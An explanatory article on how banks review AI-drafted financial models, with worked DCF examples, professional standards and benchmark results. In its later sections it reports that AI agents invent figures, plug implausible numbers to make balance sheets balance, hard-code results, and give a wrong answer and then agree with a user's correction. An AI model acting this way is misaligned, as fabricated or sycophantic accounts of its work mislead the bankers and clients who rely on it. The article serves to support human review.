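# Human review of AI-generated financial models and valuations in investment banking

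## How banks value companies and where AI does the work

Investment banks advise companies on large, infrequent transactions, such as buying or selling a company, issuing shares or borrowing. A client usually hires a bank for an opinion on what a company is worth and for help completing a deal near that figure. Bankers form the opinion with a financial model, a spreadsheet whose linked formulas turn inputs about a company into projections, a value or a return. For decades, graduates in their first years at the bank built these spreadsheets. Language models (AI systems that produce text and code) now produce some of the first drafts, as do AI agents, which are language models that use tools and files to carry out tasks with many steps.

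The result still needs human review, which means that a qualified person examines it and can correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. A bank relies on a model when it sends the output to a client, cites it to a board or uses it to set a price.

### What a client pays for

The investment banking industry earned over $140 billion in fees in 2025, according to *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on junior bankers' work, which 502 current and former bankers helped build. In the third quarter of 2026, Goldman Sachs earned $3.22 billion in investment banking fees and JPMorgan earned $3.0 billion, according to finanzen.ch's *Aktien von Goldman Sachs und JPMorgan* (2026).

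The CNA article *JPMorgan's bet on early-stage companies pays off* describes the bank's work for Pattern Group, an e-commerce company from Utah. JPMorgan was the only banker on Pattern's $225 million sale of shares to private investors in 2021 and on its $150 million credit facility in 2025. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs jointly led Pattern's stock market listing, which raised $300 million and valued the company at around $2.5 billion. Somebody had to defend the share price in the private sale, the amount Pattern could safely borrow, and the offer price in the listing.

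The number can be badly off. JPMorgan also led the listing of Circle, an issuer of digital currency, at $31 a share, and the shares then traded as high as $95. Critics said the bank had priced the shares too low and Circle could have sold them for more. Their complaint was about the bank's judgment of what investors would pay, and a reviewer has to look for errors of that kind as well as mistakes in arithmetic.

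In a takeover, the bank advises one side's board. It may also write a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether the deal price is fair to a named party from a financial point of view.

### The main models

Lau and colleagues surveyed 193 bankers to find out what juniors spend their time on, then built 100 test tasks in roughly those proportions. Of these, 37 are financial modelling, 30 are valuation and pricing, and 27 are client and marketing materials. The most common type of task is discounted cash flow analysis (18), ahead of leveraged buyout and credit models (15), trading comparables (10) and merger models (6).

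Most of the examples that follow use one invented company. It has annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of cash operating profit) of $160 million, net debt of $400 million and 50 million shares.

A three-statement model links forecasts of the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. If the company sells more on credit, for example, profit and the amount customers owe both rise, but the cash arrives later. A sound model carries that change through all three statements automatically. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity in every forecast year, so a mismatch reveals an error. The other models usually take their forecasts from this one.

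In the trading comparables method, bankers value a company using the market prices of similar listed companies. They divide each peer's enterprise value (its value to lenders and shareholders combined) by its EBITDA, then apply a typical multiple to the EBITDA of the company being valued. If the peers trade at 10 times EBITDA, the invented company is worth $1,600 million, or $24 a share after subtracting its debt. Most of the work is choosing the peers. The precedent transactions method works the same way but uses prices from past takeovers.

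A merger model combines two companies' earnings to calculate whether the buyer's earnings per share would rise ("accretion") or fall ("dilution"). Suppose a buyer earns $200 million on 100 million shares, or $2.00 per share, and acquires a business that earns $50 million. Earnings per share rise to $2.08 if the buyer pays with 20 million new shares, but fall to $1.92 if it pays with 30 million. The model also includes expected cost savings, phased in over time. In one merger task from BankerToolBench, savings eventually reach $40 million a year, and 75% of that arrives in the first year, which is $30 million before tax.

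A leveraged buyout, or LBO, is the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The term also refers to the model bankers use to test such a deal. Lau and colleagues set out the steps in order: understanding the company and the deal assumptions, gathering financials, building projections, structuring the financing, modelling cash flows and returns, running sensitivities, and packaging the result for the client. Suppose an investment fund buys the invented company for $1,600 million, borrowing $900 million and putting in $700 million of its own. Five years later, with the debt paid down to $550 million, the fund sells the company for $1,900 million and gets back $1,350 million, a return of about 14% a year. If its investors expect 20%, it can put in only about $543 million, so the most it can pay is about $1,443 million unless lenders offer more. The seller's bank can use the model to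 estimate the price at which this sort of buyer will drop out.

### One discounted cash flow in full

A discounted cash flow, or DCF, adds up expected future cash flows, each reduced to its worth today. The flows are free cash flow: what the business generates after operating costs, taxes and investment, before it pays lenders or shareholders anything. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors would want for taking this kind of risk. At 9%, $100 due in a year is worth $91.74 now, because $91.74 invested at 9% grows to $100. For a flow that arrives in year *t* the rule is:

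worth today = free cash flow ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

The invented company's free cash flow is $100 million in year 1 and grows 5% a year until year 5.

| Year | Free cash flow ($m) | Divide by | Worth today ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1.0900 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 105.0 | 1.1881 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 110.3 | 1.2950 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 115.8 | 1.4116 | 82.0 |
| 5 | 121.6 | 1.5386 | 79.0 |

The five flows are worth about $426 million today. The company will not shut down after year 5, though, so the banker needs a figure for everything that comes later, the terminal value. The usual shortcut assumes that free cash flow grows at one modest rate forever, here 2.5%:

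terminal value at year 5 = year 5 flow × (1 + growth) ÷ (discount rate − growth)

That gives 121.6 × 1.025 ÷ (0.09 − 0.025), or about $1,917 million. This is the value at the end of year 5, so it is divided by 1.5386, like the fifth cash flow, to give a discounted value of about $1,246 million.

The two parts add up to an enterprise value of about $1,672 million. Lenders have first claim on it, so subtracting $400 million of net debt (borrowings less cash) leaves about $1,272 million for shareholders. Dividing that by 50 million shares gives $25.44 a share.

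The terminal value makes up about 75% of the enterprise value. It covers years that have no detailed forecast, and it comes from a formula with only three inputs. A reviewer can look up the net debt and the share count in the company's filings, but not the perpetual growth rate from year 6 onward.

The $25.44 is only one input to the bank's opinion. The comparables gave $24, and the buyout model suggested that a fund wanting a 20% annual return would pay at most about $20.85. The bank weighs these figures without a formula and states a valuation conclusion, the value or range it puts forward as its own view.

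### Who checks what, from analyst to committee

A model traditionally passes through several ranks of bankers before a client sees any of it. Banks follow custom for most of this process and differ in the details (many have a director between the vice president and the managing director), but the division of labour is broadly similar across the industry.

The analyst, typically in the first two or three years of the job, collects the figures, builds the spreadsheet and puts its results on slides. The instructions often leave out details. Lau and colleagues left the method, peer group and assumptions open in their test requests because senior bankers make requests that way. These tasks took bankers five hours on average, and the longest took 21. Before passing the work up, the analyst is supposed to do a tie-out, which means comparing each figure with its source. The analyst also confirms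 that the balance sheet balances and looks for hard-coded values, which are numbers typed into cells where formulas should calculate them.

The associate, a former analyst or a recent business school graduate, follows formulas from cell to cell, changes an input to see whether the output moves in the right direction and by a sensible amount, and repeats at least part of the tie-out. The associate has the best chance of noticing an error such as a growth rate that feeds only the first four years of a five-year forecast.

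A vice president runs the deal from day to day and spends less time in the spreadsheet. They check whether a DCF makes sense for a company with no steady cash flow, and whether the other side's bankers would take the peer group seriously. They also check that the forecast agrees with what the company's management said recently and that revenue figures match from slide to slide.

The managing director has the client relationship and mostly sees finished pages. He or she remembers what buyers paid and what boards refused in other deals. An experienced managing director may look at $25.44 and say it is too high without being able to point to the cell that is wrong. Some work, usually a fairness opinion, then goes to a committee of senior bankers. Both rules and custom shape the committee's role in fairness opinions. A committee commonly also has to approve any lending or share underwriting that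 would put the bank's own money at risk.

Sign-off, the recorded act by which a named person accepts responsibility for the work, happens at one or more of these points. It can happen without a real review. Even in a well-run chain, each rank checks only part of the work and trusts others for the rest, so a managing director who is comfortable with $25.44 is also trusting that an associate opened the file.

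The chain also trains junior bankers. Max Adams, who coaches would-be bankers, argues in *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline* (2026) that a bank pays an analyst partly to become a senior banker in ten years. Debasish Patnaik, a McKinsey partner, makes the same point in The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*, and adds that banks are cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds. If they are right, a bank that stops having juniors build models will eventually run short of seniors who can tell when a model is wrong.

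### What the tools do in late 2026

Claims about AI in this chain vary in quality, and product launches are easy to mistake for actual use. The banks' statements are cautious and give little detail. In May 2026 Paul Uren, JPMorgan's head of investment banking for Asia Pacific, told Reuters that the bank was in the early phase of adopting AI tools across its investment banking business worldwide and that they were speeding up the preparation of materials (Shen and Li, *JPMorgan déploie des outils d'IA dans ses activités de banque d'investissement*). He did not name the tools.

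Analysts are using AI to model transactions faster and to come up with ideas for deals, according to *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*, a Wall Street Journal story that ran in the Hindustan Times. It names JPMorgan and Citigroup among the banks whose investment bankers use Felix, an AI agent from the startup Rogo. Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026) reports that Jefferies and Lazard use Rogo's software. It quotes no bank's management, but cites a banker at a client firm who said Rogo was already so much part of employees' routines that a better product from OpenAI would have trouble displacing it. According to Lau and colleagues, bankers mostly give AI separate tasks, such as drafting text, summarising filings or retrieving financial data, and keep a person in charge of the whole.

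This shows that banks use the tools, but not how much. The more detailed description of what happens inside a spreadsheet comes from the seller. 华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026), a profile of Rogo on a Chinese financial news site, describes the company's agent, Felix, working in a bank's existing Excel files, where it updates the data, rolls the forecast forward a year, refreshes the charts and changes the set of comparable companies. If free cash flow for 2027 suddenly turns negative, Felix can trace the formulas back to the assumptions that changed and propose a correction. Rogo also adapts its agents to each bank's templates and links them in sequence, so that one drafts the sale documents while another prepares the comparables and the DCF. Rogo's chief executive told the Journal that Felix had produced a first draft of a 24-page buyout presentation in 25 minutes, a job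 that would have taken people days.

Rogo's adoption figures are large, but they don't measure how many of the valuations that reached clients began as AI drafts. Rogo (2026) claimed more than 35,000 users at over 250 institutions in April, and 华尔街见闻's profile of its founder, *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*, gives 40,000 at more than 300 by August. Baird, a US bank with about 600 seats, reportedly runs some 10,000 automated tasks a week, but a task could be anything from building a full model to refreshing one chart. Some customers are also part-owners of Rogo. According to the same profile, an investment arm of JPMorgan took part in Rogo's April funding round, and Citigroup, Barclays and several other banks invested later, so these banks' praise for the product is not entirely disinterested.

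In May 2026, Anthropic launched ten finance agents, including one that builds a complete financial model from company documents and analysts' notes and another that prepares pitchbooks, the slide decks bankers use to seek business (Globes, *מהפכת ה־AI מגיעה לוול סטריט עם שלושה כלים חדשים למשקיעים*). In September, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects data from firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase to its GPT-6 Astra model. *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) reported that the product is aimed at investment bankers. The launches show that these tools are for sale, but not that a bank has used one to build a model that a client then relied on.

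Banks have gone further with AI agents in other departments. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that agents were at work in trading, treasury and wealth management in July, with "advisory functions" still to come. That phrase may well mean advice to wealthy individuals rather than to companies in a merger. One reason for holding back is the quality of the drafts. Bankers graded the output of nine AI models for Lau and colleagues and rated none of it fit to send as it stood. However, those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and more than half the bankers would have used the output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

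Two changes already affect review. First, a figure in an AI draft may have passed through several systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) describes data owners such as LSEG and PitchBook supplying both the AI laboratories and specialised startups, and Rogo in turn runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A reviewer who traces a revenue figure to the screen it came from may still be several steps from the company's filing. Second, some bankers told the Journal that clients familiar with AI now expect slide decks and financial models sooner, and the hours saved on drafting will not automatically go to checking.

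Rogo's chief executive, Gabriel Stengel, tells of a managing director who had not touched Excel in 25 years and now works directly with the AI on the kind of five-page client document that used to take three days of back and forth with analysts. He presents this as a success, and it may be one, but during those three days an analyst also checked the figures against their sources and an associate reviewed the file. Without those steps, a bank has to decide explicitly what used to be settled by habit: what someone must check before anyone relies on the work, who is qualified to check it, and who decides the price or the financing afterward.

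## How assumptions differ from sourced facts

The invented company's $25.44 valuation depends on sourced inputs and assumptions. A sourced input, such as the $400 million of net debt, is a figure that someone can check against its source document or dataset. An assumption, such as the 9% discount rate, is a figure or choice that no document can establish, so someone has to justify it. The two kinds of input go wrong in different ways, so a check that catches errors in one will miss them in the other.

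A sourced input is wrong if it disagrees with its source, or if the source is unsuitable or out of date. A banker might copy net debt correctly from the last annual report, although the company has since borrowed to buy a competitor. A tie-out catches copying errors, but it catches an outdated source only if the reviewer also checks whether the source was the right one to use.

An assumption is wrong if nobody can justify it, even if it turns out to be accurate. A banker who has good reasons in 2026 to forecast 5% growth has made a sound assumption, even if a recession follows in 2027. A banker who enters 5% because it was in the last client's file has done worse work, even if growth turns out to be exactly 5%. A tie-out won't reveal the difference, because both cells contain the same number.

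### Two changes to one valuation

Suppose a company's balance sheet shows $450 million of borrowings and $50 million of cash, and a note explains that $60 million of the borrowings falls due within a year. The person or AI agent building the model takes the $450 million and adds the $60 million again, which raises net debt from $400 million to $460 million and lowers the value from $25.44 to $24.24 a share. A reviewer can see from the balance sheet that the total already includes the $60 million. The check takes a few minutes, and the person who made the mistake will concede it at once.

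If the debt stays the same and the discount rate falls from 9% to 8%, the five yearly cash flows are worth about $438 million today, the terminal value about $1,542 million, and the shares about $31.59 each. Enterprise value rises by roughly $308 million. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) warn in *FrontierFinance*, a test of AI agents on building complete financial models, that a difference of one percentage point in the discount rate can move a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

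A reviewer can't disprove the 8% from any document. The company's filings don't contain a discount rate for valuing the company. One broker's report may use 9% and another 8%, but those are the brokers' assumptions. If the deal team had recorded that it agreed on 9%, a tie-out to that note would flag the 8%, but only as a departure from the team's decision. The reviewer has to ask why the rate is 8% and judge the answer. At 10%, the shares are worth $20.93, so a two-point change in the rate changes the value by more than $10 a share.

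In this example, correcting the error that a reviewer can find by checking a source document moves the value by $1.20 a share, while changing the assumption, which no document can disprove, moves it by $6.15. A bank that spends all its review time on tie-outs therefore leaves the part of the model with the larger effect on value unreviewed.

### How professional standards separate the two

Auditors have the clearest rules on this because company accounts contain many estimates. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets different tests for data and assumptions in its standard *AS 2501*. The auditor tests whether the company's own data is accurate and complete, or tests the controls meant to ensure this. For outside data, the auditor considers whether it is relevant and reliable. The auditor also checks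 whether the company uses the same data consistently elsewhere in its accounts, and whether it has changed its source since last year without a good reason.

The auditor first has to identify the significant assumptions. The PCAOB lists four signs that an assumption is significant: a small change in it moves the result a lot, it is open to manipulation or bias, it involves unobservable data or the company's adjustments to observable data, or it depends on the company's intention and ability to do something. The first three apply to the 9% discount rate. The auditor then judges whether each significant assumption has a reasonable basis and fits market information, past experience and the other assumptions.

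That judgement covers the assumptions in combination as well as one at a time, a point PCAOB staff repeat in *Audit Focus*. For the invented company, cutting the discount rate to 8.5% raises the value to $28.26 a share, while raising perpetual growth from 2.5% to 3% instead gives $27.65. A reviewer might accept either half-point change alone, but together they give $30.92, because both shrink the same denominator in the terminal value formula.

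*PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2025) reports that inspectors were still finding audits in which nobody had taken the first step of identifying the significant assumptions behind an estimate. A deal team working to a client's deadline is under less pressure to identify them than auditors, who have a written standard and a regulator who reads their files.

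The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) writes standards for valuers that apply where a law, a professional body or a contract requires them. The edition now in force, *International Valuation Standards* (2024), covers data and inputs in IVS 104. That chapter uses "input" for data, assumptions and adjustments alike, so the $400 million and the 9% are both inputs. Data should be accurate, complete, timely and traceable to its origin. The valuer must explain, justify and document the source, selection and use of every significant input, and a valuation does not comply if the valuer cannot sufficiently justify one. This is stricter in one respect than simply separating facts from assumptions, because the valuer must justify using a significant figure even if it was copied correctly.

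A proposed revision would tighten IVS 104 from 31 January 2028. IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) requires quality controls on all data and inputs, including those an AI system generated, and keeps the valuer responsible for compliance even when nobody can readily explain how the tool reached its figure. The draft also adds a section on information from management because, according to IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft Basis for Conclusions* (2026), some valuers had used such information without verifying it enough. The council probably drew on auditing standards here, since a June 2025 meeting agenda published by IVSC (2025) lists AS 2501 among the papers for this change. Consultation closed on 30 April 2026, and the final text may differ.

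Britain's Takeover Code governs bids for public companies. Under its Rule 28, a company that publishes a profit forecast during a bid must also publish the main assumptions behind it. It must separate the assumptions its directors can influence, such as a plan to close two factories, from those they cannot, such as the exchange rate. A reader can test the plan against the directors' record and the exchange rate against the market.

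None of these texts covers a banker's whole working model. AS 2501 binds auditors of financial statements, IVS 104 applies only where someone has adopted it, and Rule 28 concerns forecasts that companies publish. AS 2501 is still the most useful for a reviewer at a bank because it provides separate questions for each kind of figure.

### Figures that contain both

Many numbers in a valuation, such as adjusted EBITDA, are part fact and part assumption. Suppose the invented company's accounts support EBITDA of $148 million, and management reaches $160 million by adding back $12 million of restructuring costs that it calls one-off. The $12 million matches the accounts, but the claim that these costs will not recur is an assumption. At 10 times EBITDA, it adds $120 million of value, or $2.40 a share. A reviewer can check earlier years, and if the company restructured in each of the last four,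 "one-off" is hard to defend. Lau and colleagues kept nonstandard figures like this in their test tasks because bankers regularly deal with them.

Management projections are assumptions, but they can be mistaken for sourced facts because they come in a document. Checking the model line by line against the company's business plan shows only whether the forecast was copied correctly. IVSC already requires valuers to assess whether management's information is reasonable and, where a forecast departs sharply from the past, to understand why the past is a poor guide. The 2026 draft would add a specific test in which valuers compare management's earlier projections with actual results and decide whether to adjust the new ones. If the invented company's free cash flow has usually come in 10% under budget, and the bank cuts every forecast flow by 10%, the value drops to $22.10 a share. The size of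 the cut is also an assumption, but it is based on the company's past results.

Analyst consensus is the average of the forecasts that brokers' research analysts publish. A reviewer can use a dataset to check what the analysts predicted on a given day, but not what the company will earn. The average can also mislead even when the figure in the model matches its source exactly. For example, if six analysts cover a company and four cut their EBITDA forecasts to $150 million after a profit warning, while two have not updated from $180 million, the data screen shows $160 million. A reviewer who opens the six estimates would probably prefer $150 million, which would lower a valuation at 10 times EBITDA by $2 a share.

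Of all the inputs, beta looks most like a fact, since data providers publish it to two decimal places. It measures how much a share tends to move when the market moves, and it feeds the discount rate through a standard formula:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × extra return investors want for holding shares

To estimate beta, someone has to choose the market index, the period and whether to use weekly or monthly returns. Suppose five years of monthly returns give the invented company a beta of 1.20 and two years of weekly returns give 0.93. With a risk-free rate of 4.5% and an extra return of 5%, the cost of equity is 10.5% with the higher beta and 9.15% with the lower. If shareholders supply three-quarters of the funding and debt costs 4.5% after tax, the overall discount rate is 9% or almost exactly 8%, respectively. The settings chosen on a data terminal can therefore account for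 the whole gap between $25.44 and $31.59, even when every calculation is correct.

In the comparable companies analysis, each peer's share price and EBITDA are sourced inputs, while the list of peers is an assumption. If five peers trade at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 times EBITDA, the median of 10 gives $24 a share. If someone drops the two with the lowest multiples as too small to compare, the median rises to 11 and the value to $27.20, and all the remaining numbers still tie out. The IVSC draft requires a reasonable basis for comparison, including how similar the businesses are and how much verifiable data exists on them. The PCAOB has auditors examine how a pricing service found the transactions it treats as similar. A reviewer of an AI draft can likewise ask for a list of the rejected companies, because the finished page shows only the ones included.

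Synergies, the savings or extra sales that two companies expect from merging, depend on someone carrying out a plan. The $40 million of yearly savings in BankerToolBench's merger task comes from the request that set the task, so tracing the figure to its source only identifies who assumed it. For assumptions about a company's plans, the PCAOB directs auditors to the company's record of carrying out its stated plans, its budgets and minutes, its stated reasons, and its ability to act, including money, legal limits and whether any third parties are committed. Savings from closing a warehouse are easier to believe if the company has closed others on schedule and the lease allows it to leave. Under IVSC's definitions, synergies that only one buyer could achieve make a company worth more to that buyer without raising its market value.

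The diluted share count is the number of shares that would exist if people holding options and similar rights turned them into shares. Most of the information needed to calculate it is in documents. Suppose the invented company's filings show that its staff hold 4 million options to buy shares at $15. The usual method assumes that the company uses the $60 million it would receive to buy back its own shares. That has the same effect as adding $60 million to the $1,272 million of equity value and dividing by 54 million shares, which gives $24.67 a share instead of $25.44. Some judgement remains, for instance over whether holders of a convertible bond (a loan they can exchange for shares) will convert, but the bond must count as either debt or shares, not both. Reviewers do miss errors in the share count. In the 2014 sale of the software company TIBCO, a wrong count went unnoticed until after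 the parties had signed.

### Why AI drafts blur the line

An analyst who types a 9% discount rate into a model knows where it came from, and an associate can ask. In an AI draft, the system might have retrieved the 9% from a broker's report, calculated it from a beta, carried it over from an old template, or filled it in because 9% is a common discount rate, and the cell would look the same in each case.

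The usual formatting does not help much to separate assumptions from sourced facts. Bankers colour typed numbers blue and formulas black, and *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from the accountants' body ICAEW, tells reviewers to check that a model distinguishes inputs from outputs with formatting of this kind. But a sourced net debt figure of $400 million and an assumed discount rate of 9% are both typed numbers, so both are blue.

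Invented figures are harder to spot than defaults. Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals grade models that AI agents built from company filings. The agents were good at extracting information, but the graders occasionally found made-up values among otherwise valid results, and only detailed inspection revealed them. The graders also found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had inserted an implausible figure. This is worse than an ordinary wrong number because reviewers rely on an imbalance to alert them to errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Newer models may well invent fewer figures, but the remaining ones will be no easier to spot, and a reviewer who has just tied out fifty correct numbers is likely to check the next one less carefully.

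People also make careless assumptions. The human experts in the same test built sound spreadsheets, but some held costs at a flat percentage of sales, averaged a few recent years despite a visible trend, or used a constant growth rate without explaining it. But when a person built the model, a reviewer can question someone who remembers making the choice.

Questioning the AI system is less dependable. Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, told ICAEW that he asked an AI tool whether a model linked to outside files, and it answered wrongly, then agreed with him when he corrected it. A reviewer can reasonably ask the system which page a figure came from, but still has to open the page. ICAEW also suggests rephrasing the request and comparing the results. If net debt comes back as $400 million both times but the discount rate changes from 9% to 8.5%, the reviewer has good reason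 to question the discount rate first. Matching answers prove less than differing ones, because the system may have used the same default twice.

An agent can reasonably make assumptions, since bankers' requests usually leave some open, but problems arise when it doesn't record them. Lau and colleagues gave credit for recording data sources and disclosing assumptions, so the bankers who wrote the grading criteria regarded those records as part of the finished work.

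### Labels for every number

A bank can prevent much of this confusion by having whoever drafts the model, human or AI, attach one of four labels to each number.

| Label | What it records | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and page | Document, date and page or table | Net debt of $400m, from the latest balance sheet | Opens the page, compares the figure, and looks for a later or more suitable document |
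| Derived | The formula and the inputs it uses | Enterprise value of $1,672m | Recalculates it and follows it back to labelled inputs |
| Assumed, and by whom | The choice, the person who made it and the reason | Discount rate of 9%, chosen by the vice president | Questions the reason, compares it with evidence and tries plausible alternatives |
| Unresolved | What is missing or in conflict | A $15m loan that a press release mentions but the balance sheet omits | Settles it, or gets a named person to accept an assumption, before anyone relies on the model |

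Labelling is less work than it sounds because formulas automatically count as derived, so the drafter mainly has to label typed numbers. The invented company's DCF has only six: first-year cash flow, growth to year 5, discount rate, perpetual growth, net debt and share count. Net debt and share count get a page number, and the other four are assumptions. A large model has many more typed numbers, but a reviewer can change each assumption slightly and start with those that affect the value most.

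A calculated number is only as reliable as its inputs. The $25.44 is calculated correctly but depends on four assumptions, so nobody should present it as a finding from the company's accounts. The same applies to anything an AI system calculates from an unresolved figure.

A citation does not turn an assumption into a fact either. If an AI draft labels the 9% "broker's report, page 14", the label is accurate but misleading, because page 14 shows only that a broker assumed 9%. The label should name the broker, the page and the person at the bank who decided to adopt the figure. An AI agent cannot take that person's place. If the label says "Assumed by the AI agent", a reviewer can see how the number got into the cell, but nobody is responsible for defending it. IVSC takes a similar view in its proposed revision, which rewrites its definition of professional judgement to make clear that, for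 now, only a valuer can exercise it.

Having an AI system write the labels would save time, but the labels may be wrong. A bank's reviewers should open the cited page for every input that matters to the result, and for a random selection of the rest. If a cited page doesn't contain the figure, the reviewer has reason to doubt the other labels in the file.

### The objection that every fact involves judgement

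Someone could fairly object that the distinction is too neat, because a sourced input is just an assumption that somebody else made earlier. Revenue depends on when the accounting rules let a company count a sale. The balance sheet contains estimates of what customers will fail to pay and what a pension scheme will cost. The PCAOB needed a standard on estimates because audited accounts contain so many of them, and the IVSC accepts that even inputs with a factual basis often include reasoning and analysis.

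Sourced facts and assumptions have to be checked differently. Two competent reviewers with the same filing will agree on whether the company reported net debt of $400 million. They may disagree, for good reasons, about whether $400 million is the right amount to subtract from enterprise value. The source-and-page label covers only the first claim. When the second matters, the reviewer should treat it as a separate assumption and ask somebody to justify it.

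Leases are a good example. Suppose a note to the accounts shows that the invented company owes $90 million on leases, which the $400 million leaves out. The $90 million is a sourced input, but whether to count it as debt is a choice. If nothing else in the model changes, counting it lowers the value from $25.44 to $23.64 a share. But if the forecast cash flows already deduct the rent, subtracting the leases as debt counts them twice. IVSC similarly says that a valuer who deducts a pension shortfall separately should take the catch-up payments out of the cash flows. A reviewer can confirm the $90 million from the note in a minute, but has to read the forecast and talk to the person who built it before deciding whether to subtract the leases.

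## Errors in AI-built calculations and formulas

The formulas that turn inputs and assumptions into a share price can be wrong even when someone has traced every sourced input and justified every assumption. A reviewer has to check separately whether each formula points to the right cells, whether the resulting number is right, whether the method suits the case, and whether the workbook recalculates when an input changes. AI drafts often pass one of these checks and fail another.

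### One wrong cell in the discounted cash flow

In the invented company's DCF, the terminal value arrives at the end of year 5, so the formula should divide it by 1.5386, the figure for five years at 9%. If the formula points one column too far to the left, it divides by 1.4116, the figure for four years. This error raises the discounted terminal value from $1,246 million to $1,358 million and the value per share from $25.44 to $27.68.

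Excel flags a formula that divides by zero or refers to a deleted cell, but this formula divides one valid number by another, so no error message appears. The balance sheet check doesn't catch the error either, because the DCF takes figures from the three statements and feeds nothing back into them. The answer, $27.68, also looks reasonable. It lies between the values the correct model gives at discount rates of 8.5% and 9%, and the terminal value only goes from 75% to 76% of enterprise value.

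A reviewer who reads the formula will probably see the slip. A reviewer who doesn't want to read every formula can instead test the model on a problem with a known answer. If cash flow grows by 2.5% every year, including the first five, the whole company is worth the first year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. That is $100 million ÷ 0.065, or $1,538 million. With all growth set to 2.5%, the correct model gives that enterprise value, and the faulty one gives $1,640 million.

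The other kinds of failure need different checks.

| What is wrong | Example in the invented company's DCF | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original model | $25.44 |
| A formula points to the wrong cell | The terminal value formula uses four years | $27.68 |
| An input is wrong but the formulas are right | First-year cash flow is $110m instead of $100m | $28.78 |
| The method doesn't suit the case | The model discounts at the 10.5% cost of equity | $19.10 |
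| The workbook doesn't recalculate | The share value is a typed number, and the discount rate then rises to 10% | Still $25.44, when it should be $20.93 |

The $19.10 version discounts free cash flow at 10.5%, the return shareholders require. Free cash flow belongs to lenders as well as shareholders, so the discount rate has to blend the returns both groups require, which gives 9%. Every formula links to the cell its author intended, and 10.5% is a correct figure for the shareholders' return, so a reviewer will object only if they know what the discount rate is for.

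A share value entered as a fixed number instead of a formula is hard to notice because it is correct when the drafter finishes the model. If a client later asks for a different discount rate, the share value won't update, and the error may still go unnoticed.

### How good the finished models are

Two groups published tests of complete financial models in April 2026. Lau and colleagues gave nine AI models their 100 banking tasks, along with the files, company filings and market data that a junior banker would have, and asked for finished spreadsheets and slides. Bankers wrote an average of about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, each worth from 1 point if merely desirable to 10 if critical. An AI grader scored the work against these criteria, and it agreed with bankers about as often as they agreed with each other. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, earned about 58% of the points.

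In a separate exercise, 21 of the bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and judged none of it fit to send. Lau and colleagues then looked for the score that best predicted a rating of "needs light edits" or better, and settled on 80%. GPT-5.4 reached that score on 16% of tasks, and did so in all three attempts on 13%.

By a stricter count, GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. Bankers had confirmed that missing any one of these criteria would make the work unacceptable to share with a client.

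Krumdick and colleagues asked people and AI agents to build the same models from scratch. Their full test has 25 tasks, and experts graded ten of them, two for each of five kinds of model: merger, three-statement, LBO, lender and DCF. (A lender model tests whether a company can repay its debt.)

| Ten graded tasks | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
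| Average hours per model | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Models that needed rebuilding | 1 | 2 | 6 |

A financial model "needed rebuilding" if the graders thought repairing it would take longer than starting again. Opus 4.6's average score was nine points below GPT-5.4's, but three times as many of its financial models needed rebuilding.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks, including the model of Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Shockwave, where it scored 80.6% and the human 73.0%. On a three-statement model of the technology company Rackspace, it scored 49.2% and the human 77.4%. A bank that had tested GPT-5.4 only on the Johnson & Johnson deal would have had no warning that it could do so much worse on another model.

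The results don't suggest that banks should stop using AI drafts. People took 183 hours to build their ten models. GPT-5.4 built its ten in about 10 hours, and rebuilding two of them by hand would take about 37 more. That would save a bank about 136 hours, not counting repairs to the other eight. But someone would first have to identify the two that need rebuilding, and the graders spent more than two and a half hours on each task.

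### What goes wrong inside the file

Lau and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.4's failed runs step by step and sorted the failures into four types. Faulty code or formulas made up 41%, mistakes in reasoning 27%, giving up on missing data 18%, and invented figures 13%. Because these are shares of one model's failures, a bank can't use them to estimate how often a given draft will contain each type.

The largest group includes a merger model for a possible purchase of PagerDuty by Datadog, two software companies. The task was to show whether Datadog's earnings per share would rise or fall if it paid in cash, in shares, or half in each. The agent did all the arithmetic in a separate program and wrote only the results into the spreadsheet. It had written a function for inserting formulas into the cells but never used it. If a banker had changed the purchase price, none of the results would have updated.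 The workbook scored 22 out of 100.

Claude Opus 4.6 in particular tended to hard-code values. Its work looked promising, but most of the key values in its spreadsheets were typed numbers rather than formulas. Many bankers who compared pairs of AI outputs side by side later admitted that they had not checked whether the important figures came from formulas, even though they considered this check essential.

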